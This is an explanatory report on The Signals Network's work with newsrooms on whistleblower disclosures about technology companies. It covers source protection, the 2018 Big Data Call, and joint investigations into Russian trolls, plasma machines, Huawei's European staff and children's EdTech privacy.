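# The Signals Network's work with newsrooms on whistleblower disclosures about technology companies

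## What The Signals Network is and why newsrooms wanted its help

The Signals Network (TSN) is a US nonprofit that helps whistleblowers whose information reaches the public through the press. It is based in San Francisco and works internationally, and its help is free for both whistleblowers and newsrooms. It is separate from the messaging app Signal.

The Signals Network (TSN) defines a whistleblower in *How we support whistleblowers* as anyone who has publicly disclosed, or is thinking of disclosing, a threat or harm to the public interest that they learned of through work. An older definition in *Media Sponsors*, TSN's fundraising sheet for news organizations, covered only people whose information had already led to a published report. The newer definition also includes people who have not yet decided whether to speak. A journalist's "source" is a broader category that includes people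 who are not whistleblowers, such as a press officer who briefs a reporter or a neighbor who saw a fire.

Gilles Raymond, a French entrepreneur, founded TSN in 2017, the year after Cheetah Mobile bought his news business, News Republic, for $57 million. Rowan Philp's *A New Collaboration Sets a Higher Bar for Working with Whistleblowers*, a 2018 article for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), reports that Raymond gave TSN about $300,000 to start. TSN had other founders too, and Whistleblowing International Network's directory entry, *The Signals Network (International)*, lists the founders as journalists, whistleblowers and lawyers. The organization has stayed small, with an annual budget of $1 million according to Halgand-Mishra's slides for a 2025 GIJN event.

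Delphine Halgand-Mishra has been TSN's executive director since its early days. She was previously US director of Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organization, where she worked for the release of Jason Rezaian, a Washington Post correspondent imprisoned in Iran. She also worked closely with the family of Jeffrey Sterling, a CIA whistleblower who went to prison. She told GIJN that "nobody cared" when she tried to draw attention to his treatment, and that she joined TSN because of that frustration.

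### Stories that collapsed

Holger Stark, the investigations director of the German weekly Die Zeit, could recall at least three major stories of his that collapsed when a potential whistleblower withdrew. Each time, he and his colleagues had lacked the knowledge and resources to guarantee the legal, physical, reputational or psychological protection the person needed. Stark did not name the stories, so outsiders cannot judge what the public lost. He was also speaking as a partner in TSN's first project, although reporters have little to gain from publicizing investigations that failed.

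Newsrooms also struggled to look after the sources who did come forward. In 2010 Stark coordinated the magazine Der Spiegel's coverage of the secret US documents leaked by Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst. In 2013 he worked on the files of Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. He told GIJN that an investigative team in those years was a "one-stop shop", where the same journalists who checked the documents also had to deal with the source's legal, personal and logistical troubles. "We found it overwhelming", he said. In a statement supporting TSN, Snowden said that sources in 2013 had to piece their protection together "journalist by journalist", in secret and with crude tools.

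Most whistleblowers are in less danger than Manning or Snowden, but ordinary employees still face many possible reprisals. *Working with Whistleblowers* (2017), a guide for reporters, lists isolation, surveillance, dismissal, lawsuits and criminal investigation among them. It was published by Government Accountability Project, a US group that has represented and advised whistleblowers since 1977. The guide also explains that anonymity often fails because the employer may well remember who complained before the story appeared. It cites a survey which found that more than 95% of whistleblowers first try to solve the problem inside the organization.

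Raymond asked whistleblowers what they had needed most, and was surprised that the most common answer was psychological support. In *Whistleblowers Need A Safety Net, So We Made One*, published by BuzzFeed News in June 2018, he wrote that people who had lived private lives became public figures overnight and that their families came under pressure with them. He did not say how many people he had consulted, so the ranking is suggestive at best, but it helps explain why TSN was not set up only as a law office. Whistleblowers in the United States could already turn to specialist lawyers, including those at the Government Accountability Project. Raymond wanted a service that would work across borders and add counseling and digital security to the legal help.

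### What a newsroom can give a source

Stark's account suggests that cost and expertise were part of the reason Die Zeit did not hire the lawyer, rent the apartment and pay the therapist itself. The other reason was professional ethics.

Journalists in the United States often look to the Society of Professional Journalists' voluntary *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014). Under the heading "Act Independently", it advises them to avoid conflicts of interest, "real or perceived", be wary of sources who offer information for favors or money, and refuse to pay for access to news.

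The Society's ethics committee has applied the principle to benefits in kind as well as cash. In a statement reprinted by the Canadian Journalism Foundation, the committee voiced concern about the spread of payments to sources and cited the television network ABC, which had paid for a three-night hotel stay for the grandparents of Caylee Anthony, a Florida child whose death drew national coverage. The committee argued that a news organization that pays people while covering them develops an "ownership" interest in the story, and that the public can then reasonably doubt that the reporting is fair. In the Society of Professional Journalists' 2024 *SPJ Ethics Committee denounces checkbook journalism with news coverage of Trump’s trial*, the Society's president, Ashanti Blaize-Hopkins, gave the further example of a company jet that carried a father and his kidnapped child home from South America.

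Hotel rooms and flights are also things a frightened whistleblower may need. Read strictly, the code could allow them, since a safe house for somebody under threat doesn't buy an interview. But to outsiders, the payment would look much like paying for one. A company accused of wrongdoing could tell the public that its accuser was living at the newspaper's expense, and the newspaper would have a financial reason to want its witness to be right. That suspicion would hurt the whistleblower as much as the paper, because the disclosure is only useful if people believe it.

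Money aside, a reporter and a source want different things. In *Journalist's tool kit for working with vulnerable sources*, guidelines she developed at the Poynter Institute with the broadcaster NPR, McBride (2025) reminds journalists that their primary loyalty is to the audience and the story. She says they therefore cannot also take primary responsibility for the source's best interest, and should encourage a source who struggles to speak up for themself to rely on another trusted person. The conflict is clearest over legal advice. The Government Accountability Project concedes that some whistleblowers stop talking to reporters once they consult a lawyer, because a lawyer's duty is to reduce the client's risk and talking to the press is risky. If a newspaper chose and paid the source's lawyer, that lawyer might have to give advice that ended the newspaper's story.

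Specialists disagree about whether a reporter should recommend a lawyer to a source. The Government Accountability Project wants reporters to research the field and match the source with the right lawyer, since most lawyers have no experience of whistleblower law. Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* warns that a referral damages the reporter's relationship with the lawyer if the source proves unreliable, and with the source if the lawyer does. The Initiative would prefer newsrooms to publish a page of vetted resources that anyone can use. A list of links seems inadequate for someone who may be sued next week, so the argument for a personal referral looks stronger, although the Government Accountability Project is itself one of the groups to which reporters would refer people.

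Reporters could avoid this difficulty by sending the source to TSN, a single outside organization that would decide for itself whether to help and would find the lawyer or therapist. Raymond planned for a group of legal experts, a trusted whistleblower and a media representative to vet each applicant, partly because some supposed whistleblowers might be working for governments or the rich and powerful.

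In The Signals Network's *Media Sponsors*, Halgand-Mishra put the ethical point more bluntly than the codes do, telling prospective donors that the media "cannot" give whistleblowers legal help or safe housing "for ethical reasons". No clause of the Society's code goes that far, and she was raising money. In the same sheet, TSN invites news organizations to sponsor it for between $2,500 and $50,000 and assures them that sponsors get no preferential treatment. A sponsor's money therefore supports TSN's work in general rather than one chosen witness. TSN also undertakes, in its entry with the Whistleblowing International Network, to keep its advice independent of the journalist and of any sponsor. The arrangement puts distance between a newspaper and its source, but some of the conflict remains when TSN helps a sponsor's own source.

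### The basic protections, in an invented case

Suppose Maria is an engineer at a company that makes sleep-tracking wristbands. She finds internal emails about selling customers' health readings to insurers, which the company has publicly denied doing. She keeps copies and thinks about contacting a newspaper.

Her first obstacle is the non-disclosure agreement (NDA) Maria signed on her first day, a contract that forbids a worker to reveal an employer's information. If she hands over the emails, the company can sue her for breaking it, even if the newspaper has signed nothing. The law sometimes overrides an NDA. Government Accountability Project's *Working with Whistleblowers as a Journalist* explains that US law requires federal agencies to tell their employees that whistleblowing rights override any secrecy agreement. But Maria works for a private company, so she has to look for protection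 among more than 60 federal statutes and many state and local laws. Her protection can depend on whether she takes the emails to a regulator or to the press. Rastello's *Why requests from would-be whistleblowers are surging* reports that Tyler Shultz, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos and later joined TSN's board, believes corporate secrecy and heavy-handed NDAs have worsened since his case.

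So Maria sees a lawyer first. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, so she can describe the emails and the NDA candidly. The company ordinarily cannot force her or the lawyer to repeat the conversation in court. But discussing the emails with a lawyer does not make the emails themselves privileged, and Maria can lose the privilege if she shares the lawyer's advice with others, including the reporter.

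TSN has its own lawyers, and according to The Signals Network, privilege covers communications with its clients who are seeking legal advice. Its staff treat other information as confidential, which is a weaker protection. TSN represents someone who asks for help only after it has confirmed this in writing and the person has signed a retainer agreement, the contract that engages a lawyer. The sponsorship sheet described all communications between TSN and whistleblowers as privileged, but Maria would do better to rely on TSN's narrower statement.

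Maria next approaches a reporter, who promises not to name her. Journalists treat such a promise as a duty, but an honest reporter tells her at the start that the law backs it unevenly. Many US states have shield laws, which let reporters refuse to identify a confidential source, or courts that recognize a similar privilege. The Government Accountability Project warns that there is no federal shield law, and a reporter who defies a judge's order to name a source can go to jail for contempt of court.

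Maria's safety depends as much on how she contacts the reporter as on what the reporter promises. Encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. If Maria sends an encrypted email, an investigator who intercepts it cannot read the text but can still see the sender, recipient, time and subject line, which may be enough to identify her. Encryption also won't protect her if she types the message on a company laptop that records her keystrokes. She might send the documents through SecureDrop, a system that newsrooms run to receive files from sources. The reporter then has to handle the files carefully, because printers can leave nearly invisible identifying marks on a page, and a detail that only Maria knew can also give her away.

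Suppose the wristbands sell across Europe and the reporter wants to bring in newspapers in Germany and France. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with the Press* defines an embargo as an agreement not to publish information until a set date and time. If all the newspapers agree to the same embargo, none of them can rush out a half-checked version to beat the others, and Maria knows in advance when the story will be published. But the embargo does not hide her identity, and each newspaper that joins brings in more people who might reveal it by accident.

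A support organization could create the same danger, so under its original 2018 plan, TSN gave newsrooms a list of lawyers willing to work for free but dealt with whistleblowers itself only after publication. Halgand-Mishra wanted to preserve the source's privileged relationships with the journalist and the lawyer. "We don't want to be a potential weakness in any legal case", she told GIJN. This precaution limited the help available before publication, the stage at which Stark's three sources had withdrawn. The plan offered sources like them a lawyer's name and a secure channel at that stage, but counseling and safe housing only after publication.

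### From coordination to source support

TSN's work with newsrooms has gone through these stages:

- 2017: Raymond founds the organization.
- 2018: TSN and five news outlets issue the Big Data Call, a joint public appeal for insiders to report the misuse of personal data. TSN begins to coordinate groups of newsrooms, which means managing the logistics of a shared story and leaving the reporting to the journalists.
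- 2019 to 2022: Groups of outlets publish investigations together with TSN's coordination. TSN also supports individual whistleblowers during these years.
- Since then: TSN has stopped coordinating newsrooms, as it confirms in The Signals Network's *How We Work With Journalists*, and supports individual sources, often at a journalist's request.

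## Setting up a joint appeal to insiders, 2018 to 2019

TSN was already talking to newspapers about a joint project in 2017. Claire Newell, investigations editor of The Daily Telegraph, a conservative British newspaper, recalled those talks in Tobitt's article in the trade magazine Press Gazette, *Telegraph joins four US and European publishers to launch collaborative investigation*. TSN had met several UK publications, and Newell was pleased that it chose hers. She expected a group of newsrooms to take on larger projects than one paper could, with a big team to examine leads and more support for whistleblowers.

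*How The Signals Network Protects Whistleblowers* (2020) is an interview with Halgand-Mishra by Il Fatto Quotidiano, an Italian daily that had just become a TSN partner. She said TSN looked for partners across the political spectrum that had large audiences and a record of in-depth reporting. She argued that state or private interests had captured too many European media outlets, and that newsrooms working together across borders could protect a story from those interests.

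### Choosing the subject

In March 2018 TSN gathered representatives of more than half a dozen news outlets in France. According to GIJN, each outlet submitted the three subjects it thought would benefit most from a public appeal to insiders. Abuses in the pharmaceutical industry and government corruption appeared on many lists. Only the misuse of big data (very large collections of information, much of it about individuals) appeared on every list, and the outlets chose it in a vote.

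Stark and his colleagues had had to wait for Manning and Snowden to come forward, but Raymond wanted newsrooms to take the initiative. In his launch-day essay for BuzzFeed News, he proposed that reporters and editors decide for themselves what to investigate by regularly picking a subject and appealing to the public for information. He imagined eighty media groups doing this every few months. But the vote in France showed only what editors wanted to investigate, not how many people had evidence about big data or were ready to talk. Insiders at drug companies might have responded in greater numbers.

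Stark told GIJN that he was interested in car makers, car insurers, health insurers and the companies that make voice assistants, as well as Google and Microsoft.

### Agreeing the terms

Five outlets joined the appeal: Die Zeit, The Daily Telegraph, the French investigative site Mediapart, the US investigative site The Intercept, and WikiTribune, a news site founded by Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales. Halgand-Mishra conceded that some outlets TSN had invited did not join, but did not name them.

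The Signals Network (2018) announced in its launch press release that the partners would share the information they received, investigate together, coordinate the nature and format of their stories, and respect a common embargo. The newsrooms also agreed to take turns monitoring incoming messages.

Each partner remained free not to publish a story, for example if an editor doubted it or thought it would be of little interest to local readers. Partners that did publish would probably adapt the agreed material to their own countries.

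The five partners arranged to receive every tip at the same time, and Halgand-Mishra told Il Fatto Quotidiano that this protected the information from owners and governments. An owner might press one newspaper's editors to bury a tip, but the other four would still have it. However, a source who trusted one newsroom had to accept that the other four would get the message too. TSN advertised more than 30 full-time investigative journalists across the five outlets.

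By the launch, the partners were holding a weekly call, but when GIJN interviewed two of them, it was still unclear how the five groups would work together to verify and report what came in.

### Wording the appeal

The wording of the Big Data Call caused intense legal wrangling, Stark told GIJN, because the partners' countries have different laws. Language that might have been fine in Europe was risky in the United States, where prosecutors might treat it as incitement to commit a crime. The partners also worried about appearing to encourage people to break their contracts. In the invented case of Maria, the wristband engineer, the company might try to sue both her and a newspaper that had publicly urged her to hand over company emails.

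The partners therefore left out any request for confidential documents. They wrote simply that they welcomed information from whistleblowers within the technology industry.

The Telegraph's *The Big Data Call for information*, a web page from 2019 or later, gives a fuller version of the text. The partners addressed people who "act in good faith" and have information suggesting that powerful corporations with access to big data are harming, exploiting or misleading the public. They listed social media, marketing, healthcare, law enforcement and machine learning as possible fields, and invited insiders to explain why a company had chosen a particular product update.

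The partners also asked for "specific evidence of wrongdoing" and told sources they could send documents over Signal. In practice, specific evidence is often a document, so although the partners had stopped requesting confidential papers, they were still willing to receive them. This caution protected the newspapers more than someone like Maria. The newspapers could truthfully tell a court that they had never asked for the emails, but she would still have broken her NDA by sending them.

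As an example of how far US prosecutors might go, Halgand-Mishra pointed out in 2020 that three counts in the indictment of Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, rested purely on the publication of government secrets. His case is only loosely comparable, since the Big Data Call concerned companies' conduct. TSN states in its description of its services that it does not "request, encourage or counsel" potential whistleblowers to act unlawfully.

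### Opening the channels

The five outlets published the appeal on June 21, 2018, and opened two shared channels. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit whose board Snowden then led, contributed expertise in online security. One channel was a phone number on the messaging app Signal, and the other was a set of email addresses, one for each outlet, for messages encrypted with PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"). Anyone can encrypt a message with a PGP public key, but only a holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The Telegraph's page gives a single public key for all the addresses, so the secrecy of every encrypted email depended on one private key.

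The partners told insiders who wanted to answer the appeal to include the words "The Big Data Call" in their message. Signal was probably the best choice, because it hides the content of messages and, as The Telegraph told its readers, keeps no log of who communicates with whom. Insiders could use it to send text and documents, but nobody would answer a call.

Email was riskier, because PGP leaves the recipient's address visible. By 2019 the partners listed seven addresses, and six began with "whistleblower" or its French equivalent. An employer who saw one of those in a mail log could probably guess the email's purpose without reading it. The Telegraph warned its readers that third parties might be able to trace their emails.

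Maria could also mail a letter. The partners advised sources to use a public mailbox away from home and work, omit the return address, and remember that an envelope can carry fingerprints and handwriting. The partners promised that all of them would receive Signal and email tips simultaneously, but a letter went to only one newsroom. A source who sent one therefore lost the protection against interference by the newsroom's owner, at least until that newsroom shared the letter.

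Wales told GIJN that nothing is impenetrable but that the project was using the right tools. Even strong encryption cannot protect a source who is writing to an impostor. According to Drop Site News' *A Third Party Breached The Intercept’s Signal Tip Line*, an outsider later took over The Intercept's own tip line and communicated with prospective sources while claiming to work for the outlet. There is no evidence that this involved the shared number, but anyone who gained control of a number that several newsrooms advertised could have deceived every newsroom's sources.

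### The original division of labor

The 2018 plan divided responsibility for the story from responsibility for the source's welfare, in three stages:

- Before reporting, the media partners issued the appeal and received the tips. If a source asked for legal help, they could refer the person to a list of volunteer lawyers that TSN had compiled. The lawyers in its network included Ben Wizner, Snowden's lead attorney, and William Bourdon, who had acted for several prominent European sources.
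- During reporting, the partners chose the stories and investigated them together. TSN stayed out.
- After publication, the journalists stepped back and TSN offered selected whistleblowers legal, psychological, practical and public-relations support.

The Signals Network (TSN) had work to do before the reporting began. In its launch statement, *Coordinated Investigation on Misuse of Big Data* (2018), it offered partners "upstream" project management and help designing procedures to keep sources' information confidential. TSN could organize the newsrooms without knowing who their sources were.

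Halgand-Mishra kept TSN away from sources until publication so that it would have no names to give up if a company's lawyers questioned its staff in a legal case. A nonprofit that only arranged counseling or a safe apartment would have had a weaker claim to secrecy than a lawyer or a reporter.

This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't fit the rule's timing well. An anonymous source is still at risk after publication, and the employer may well start looking for the leak that day. If contact with TSN could expose Maria in the week before the story ran, it could also expose her in the week after. The risk falls sharply only when her name becomes public, and Halgand-Mishra told GIJN that support was much easier "once their identity is known".

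The rule also limited the help TSN could give at the stage when Stark's sources had withdrawn. A volunteer lawyer could explain Maria's NDA to her but could not treat her anxiety or find her somewhere to stay. TSN later dropped the rule, and The Signals Network's *Impact* records that it supported the Facebook content moderator Daniel Motaung before his story appeared. TSN's own lawyers now give clients privileged advice on the risks of speaking to the press, which removes much of the original objection to early contact.

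### Was the appeal about Facebook?

The Big Data Call launched three months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which the Observer, Channel 4 News and the New York Times reported that a data firm had allegedly harvested the data of 50 million Facebook users to influence US presidential elections. Tobitt described the appeal as following "in the wake" of the scandal, although Halgand-Mishra told GIJN that the outlets had chosen their subject two weeks before the scandal broke.

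The scandal may still have influenced the text, which the partners released in June. In the version on the Telegraph's page, they mentioned accusations that corporations and governments had used big data to manipulate the democratic process, but they did not single out Facebook. In its own announcement, The Intercept asked for information about the abuse of personal data by a social network, a health care company, a government, a marketing firm or anyone else who collects it on an enormous scale.

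There is no record of The Signals Network (TSN) ever coordinating a group of newsrooms to investigate Facebook. Its *TSN Past Media Collaborations*, which gives only examples, covers educational software, working conditions at the Chinese technology company Huawei, blood plasma machines and tax avoidance in Luxembourg. *TSN in the News*, a much longer list of press coverage from 2018 to 2026, includes several articles about Facebook but no joint investigation of it. Neither list is conclusive, because both omit the first story to come out of the Big Data Call, about a Russian "troll factory". Still, TSN would have had good reason to publicize a joint investigation of such a famous company.

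TSN's connection with Facebook is mainly through individual sources such as Motaung. Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal research in 2021, has publicly thanked TSN for supporting whistleblowers, but she did not make her disclosures through one of its collaborations. She worked with the Wall Street Journal reporter Jeff Horwitz, and GIJN quoted her as saying, "I auditioned Jeff for a while". The shared channels of the Big Data Call offered sources a larger audience and more protection from owners, but did not let them vet a reporter in this way.

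### Members and audience

The membership changed over the first year, and TSN announced a new combined audience as it did:

| Date | Outlets | Claimed audience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Die Zeit, Mediapart, The Daily Telegraph, The Intercept, WikiTribune | 46 million |
| January 2019 | El Mundo (Spain) and Republik (Switzerland) join; WikiTribune is no longer listed | 66 million |
| June 2019 | The Miami Herald and its US parent company McClatchy join | 144 million |

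Tobitt (2019) reported in *Telegraph and four European partners publish first investigation* that WikiTribune had dropped its entire editorial team to rely on community members and citizen journalists. The Intercept stayed on the list but did not take part in that first publication, in May 2019. Tobitt reported that it might join later stories. Halgand-Mishra had hoped to issue a second appeal on a new subject in the fall of 2018, but in June 2019 TSN was still adding partners to the first one. It had seven outlets by then, far fewer than Raymond's eighty.

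The audience tripled in a year mainly because McClatchy joined, adding 78 million people, more than the other six partners had together. By contrast, The Signals Network claimed 65 million for the five outlets that published in May, only a million fewer than it had claimed in January for those five plus The Intercept.

These totals describe how many people the outlets might reach, and TSN did not explain in its announcements how it had counted them. TSN called the 46 million "people", The Intercept called them "readers", and GIJN called them "readers and users". Adding audiences together can also count a person twice. If two newspapers each have 10 million visitors a month and 2 million people visit both, their combined audience is 18 million people, not 20 million. If one in fifty of them opens a particular article, it has 360,000 readers, and fewer if one of the newspapers does not run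 it.

The partners used the figure to attract sources, offering whistleblowers on the Telegraph's page "the chance to reach a global audience of more than 144 million". This was accurate as a description of the potential audience. TSN was less careful in its later account of its work with journalists, which claims that the investigations it helped to publish reached "hundreds of millions of readers in six languages", again without explaining how it got the figure. The number of people who had read an earlier story would be more useful to someone deciding whether to risk a career.

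## Checking disclosures and publishing them together, 2019 to 2022

The Signals Network (TSN) described to journalists a procedure in which a source first gave information to a partner. Editors and reporters from the outlets then reviewed the promising tips together, verified them, analyzed the evidence and decided what story it supported. Each outlet published its own version under the common embargo. TSN managed the logistics, and after publication it used the stories to "rally for accountability and concrete changes".

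The newsrooms, not TSN, were responsible for verifying disclosures. Journalists check whether a disclosure is authentic, accurate and in the public interest. An authentic document can still be wrong. For example, reporters might establish that Maria's emails came from the wristband company, but a sales manager may have boasted in them about a deal with an insurer that later fell through. To confirm the deal, the reporters would need a contract, a payment or a second person who knew about it, and they would have to put the allegation to the company.

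Five newsrooms can do more of this checking than one, but if they all work from the same emails, their five matching stories are not independent confirmations.

### The troll factory, May 2019

Die Zeit, El Mundo, Mediapart, Republik and The Daily Telegraph published the first joint investigation in mid-May 2019, on Russia's "troll factory", an online disinformation operation that had allegedly tried to influence elections around the world. The Signals Network said the articles exposed previously unreported connections between the heart of the operation and a Spanish company. The Telegraph concentrated on Britain and, according to Tobitt, reported that a developer trained in the UK had created software that the troll factory may have used to influence the 2016 Brexit referendum.

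TSN said the articles resulted from the Big Data Call. According to Tobitt, the source also took his allegations to Bellingcat, an investigative website that had no part in the appeal, and the publishers and Bellingcat cooperated after realizing they were working on the same story. Both accounts could be true, since the source could have answered the appeal and also written to Bellingcat. But he was evidently willing to approach journalists outside the partnership, so he might have come forward without the appeal, and neither account establishes whom he contacted first. Raymond called the publication "the first public confirmation" that such a call could reveal massive wrongdoing, but one source who also went to Bellingcat is weak evidence for that.

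The episode also showed that the common embargo binds only the outlets that have agreed to it. Bellingcat could have published first if it had not chosen to cooperate.

The story is hard to judge from these accounts because neither TSN nor Tobitt named the Spanish company, gave its reply or explained how the reporters tested the source's allegations. The Telegraph's "may have" was cautious, and even proof that the troll factory had used the software would not show that this changed any votes. TSN's account of its past collaborations lists no official response to the investigation.

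### The Plasma Files, July 2020

The next joint investigation was about medical equipment, and the partners had far more documents to work with. Whistleblowers gave them hundreds about machines that collect blood plasma, made by the Massachusetts company Haemonetics. The Miami Herald's *Plasma Files* found that customers at plasma centers and other healthcare facilities in the United States had reported particles more than 150 times between 2005 and 2019. In a 2011 internal email, a worried Haemonetics specialist asked colleagues whether they knew "100% sure" what was floating in the plasma.

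The documents were detailed but did not establish whether the particles had hurt anyone. The partners asked outside specialists and published their answers, which weakened the story. Dirk Walter, a particle expert at the University of Giessen, told them that the available data did not allow a toxicological assessment of the risk to patients. Jeffrey Winters of the Mayo Clinic thought short-term harm was unlikely but was concerned about the long term.

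Haemonetics acknowledged more than 2,000 customer reports of particles over 15 years, many more than the partners had counted in the United States. It compared them with more than 360 million collection procedures, a rate of about 0.0006%. It also told the trade site MassDevice that the consortium had combined isolated, resolved matters to reach "false and misleading conclusions". Its objections included the use of "ban" for the French authorities' precautionary suspension of one disposable kit in 2018. The Herald had reported that this was the only kit then in use with the machine in France, so "ban" described the practical effect better than the legal decision.

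This time TSN did more than arrange logistics: it also gave some of the whistleblowers legal support, as it disclosed in *International Investigation into the Plasma Files*. On publication day, it joined the Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte, a French whistleblower support group, in filing an information request with the French health minister, Olivier Véran. The request concerned how the authorities had withdrawn and quarantined the machines, according to Réseau Environnement Santé, an environmental health network that co-founded the Maison. TSN and the Maison reserved the right to take the matter to France's document-access commission and then to its highest administrative court.

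TSN was engaged in advocacy, pressing a government over the same affair in which it was organizing the reporters and helping some of their sources. This did not make the documents less authentic, but Haemonetics could reasonably have questioned TSN's neutrality. The partners would have answered that their own journalists had done the checking.

The French suspension came almost two years before the Plasma Files, so the joint investigation cannot have caused it. The US Food and Drug Administration did not answer the Herald's specific questions about the particles.

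### Huawei's staff in Europe, January 2021

El Mundo, The Daily Telegraph, Republik and the German site netzpolitik.org spent months investigating how the Chinese technology company Huawei treated its European workforce. In its announcement, *International Investigation into Huawei Work Conditions*, The Signals Network described its role as coordinating the logistics. It did not attribute the story to the Big Data Call, but ended by repeating the call's invitation to insiders.

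Laufer and Fanta wrote netzpolitik.org's version, *How Huawei controls its employees in Europe*. They drew on internal documents, covert recordings, court cases and interviews with former Huawei employees in several European countries. The most important document was a Chinese-language rule book for staff on foreign assignments. In it, Huawei ordered employees who had obtained residency in an EU country, or whose spouses were permanent EU residents, to leave Europe "as soon as possible" or lose their jobs.

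A former employee called Joe described being pressured to transfer. Huawei had sent him from China to Switzerland, and wanted to move him again after his girlfriend became pregnant there. In mid-2018 he secretly filmed a human resources manager telling him that the company had the right to decide where he worked. He refused to move, and left Huawei in spring 2019. The reporters watched the video, so they did not have to rely on his memory of the conversation. Switzerland is outside the EU, so his case is better evidence of the company's attitude to transfers than of how it enforced the residency rule.

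The court cases were stronger evidence, because judges had already heard both sides. In November 2020 a labor court in Madrid found that Huawei had discriminated against five middle-aged Spanish employees because of their age, and awarded them 20,000 euros each. A Chinese woman who worked in finance for Huawei in Spain also won her case, after the company dismissed her during fertility treatment that followed two miscarriages. Huawei pointed out that the Spanish courts had never ruled that it dismissed her because of pregnancy.

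Laufer and Fanta questioned some of what their sources told them. One former employee said that 99.9% of the management was Chinese. The reporters wrote that this was probably an exaggeration and printed Huawei's own figure, that 59% of managers were staff deployed from China. They also reported that some former employees spoke well of the company. They left out the details of several older workers' dismissals because Huawei might have been able to identify them, so readers have to trust the reporters on those cases.

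Huawei confirmed in principle that rules like the one on residency had existed, and said employees knew the conditions of a foreign assignment in advance. Days later, a spokesperson said the residency rule was no longer valid but would not say when it had ended. The company denied age discrimination and said it complied with European labor law.

Bicheno (2021) wrote in *International investigation alleges anti-Western discrimination within Huawei*, on the trade site Telecoms.com, that he knew of current employees whose experience seemed to contradict the findings. At least one was a Chinese employee who had married an EU citizen and had heard nothing from human resources. A Huawei spokesperson also told The Telegraph that the company had never applied the policy in the UK. These examples suggest that Huawei enforced the policy unevenly, but they cast little doubt on its existence, which Huawei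 had confirmed. Bicheno himself thought the company could have gone much further in refuting the claims if they were baseless.

Bicheno also compared the partners' versions. The Telegraph and El Mundo led with the rule on marriage, Republik focused on a couple of personal accounts, and netzpolitik.org wrote about the "wolf culture" that Huawei's founder liked to praise. He described the investigation as the work of "a consortium called the Signals Network", crediting TSN with reporting that the four newsrooms had done.

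Huawei had dropped the residency rule by the time the stories appeared, but without a date for the change, nobody can tell whether the reporters' questions contributed to it. TSN does not claim that the investigation had any effect.

### EdTech Exposed, May 2022

The LuxLetters, a joint investigation of tax avoidance in Luxembourg, also relied on whistleblowers. The Signals Network dates its announcement July 1, 2020, but the story appeared on July 1, 2021.

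The last large collaboration, EdTech Exposed, began instead with technical research by Human Rights Watch, an international advocacy organization. During the Covid-19 school closures, governments had recommended educational technology ("EdTech") to children learning at home. Human Rights Watch's *How Dare They Peep into My Private Life?* (2022) reviewed the emergency education plans of 68 of the world's most populous countries and found that 49 had adopted online learning. It tested 163 products that those governments had endorsed: 39 apps, 90 websites and 34 available as both. Where a ministry had recommended a large number of products, it tested at most ten, chosen at random.

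The researchers examined 73 apps by static analysis, which means reading an app's code to see what it can do. For eight of the apps, they also commissioned dynamic analysis, which means running the app and observing what data it sends and to whom. Children in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey helped by spending a day using an app their own government had recommended while an analyst recorded the traffic. To check websites, the researchers used Blacklight, a free tool from the news organization The Markup that imitates a visitor and detects trackers. They ran it through a connection in the relevant country because early tests had shown that websites tracked visitors differently depending on their apparent location.

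Human Rights Watch found that 145 of the 163 products, or 89%, appeared to handle data in ways that put children's rights at risk, helped to undermine them or infringed them. Of 42 governments that had built their own products, 39 had made at least some that did so. Human Rights Watch first announced the figures as 146 of 164, also 89%.

That percentage includes products that could monitor children, whether or not they did. An app can contain tracking code that never runs, and static analysis cannot show whether the code runs. The researchers also tested each product at only one time between March and August 2021, with further checks that November. They stopped at the login page when a website required proof that a child was a real student, because they would not impersonate one. Some companies replied that the pages outside the login were meant for adults and that their virtual classrooms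 protected privacy. Human Rights Watch answered that governments had still recommended those pages for children.

*Governments Harm Children's Rights in Online Learning* (2022) reports that Human Rights Watch contacted 95 EdTech companies and 48 responded, along with 78 advertising technology companies and 10 of the 49 governments. Several EdTech companies denied collecting children's data. The advertising companies said they had not known they were receiving this data, and that their clients were responsible for not sending it.

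TSN gave more than 25 journalists from 13 media organizations early access to the report, the data and the technical evidence. Over six weeks, it worked with them and Human Rights Watch so that each outlet had findings for its own region and could question the researchers. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram wrote about platforms in Texas schools, Mediapart about the dilemma facing French teachers, and Chosun Ilbo about South Korea's public educational broadcaster. Most of the stories that TSN lists appeared on May 25, 2022, the day Human Rights Watch released its report. The Miami Herald published its coverage on May 26.

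Human Rights Watch also paid TSN to set up the consortium. The Signals Network (2022) disclosed the payment, which helps readers judge the arrangement, and said that the consortium operated independently. The journalists were free to choose their own angles. But unlike TSN's general sponsors, Human Rights Watch had done the research that the consortium was reporting on, and was launching a campaign on the same subject. The journalists added local reporting and could question the researchers, but the central figure came from one study, and neither Human Rights Watch nor TSN said that any partner had repeated the tests.

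In July, Human Rights Watch (2022) released privacy profiles and technical data for all 163 products, so outside experts could then examine the evidence in more detail. Releasing evidence was easier here than in the Huawei investigation, because publishing a scan of a website does not expose a source.

### What changed after EdTech Exposed

The education departments of New South Wales and Victoria, Australia's two most populous states, promised to investigate the software they used, according to iTnews' *Edtech vendors invaded student privacy*. The Australian broadcaster ABC was one of the partners, so the joint coverage may have helped bring about these promises, though iTnews linked them to Human Rights Watch's accusations. A promise to investigate also doesn't mean the software will change.

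The best-documented changes happened in Brazil almost a year later. The Signals Network says that a follow-up investigation by Human Rights Watch led a state government to remove "all surveillance tracking" from its educational website. Human Rights Watch (2023) identified the state as Minas Gerais and described the change more narrowly, as the removal of all advertising tracking. The Brazilian Report (2023) dated the removal to March 2023, after someone notified the state's education secretariat. Human Rights Watch didn't publish its follow-up until April, so news coverage of that report cannot have caused the change. The research and the warning to the secretariat seem to have been the direct cause. The 2022 consortium may have contributed, but there is no evidence that it did.

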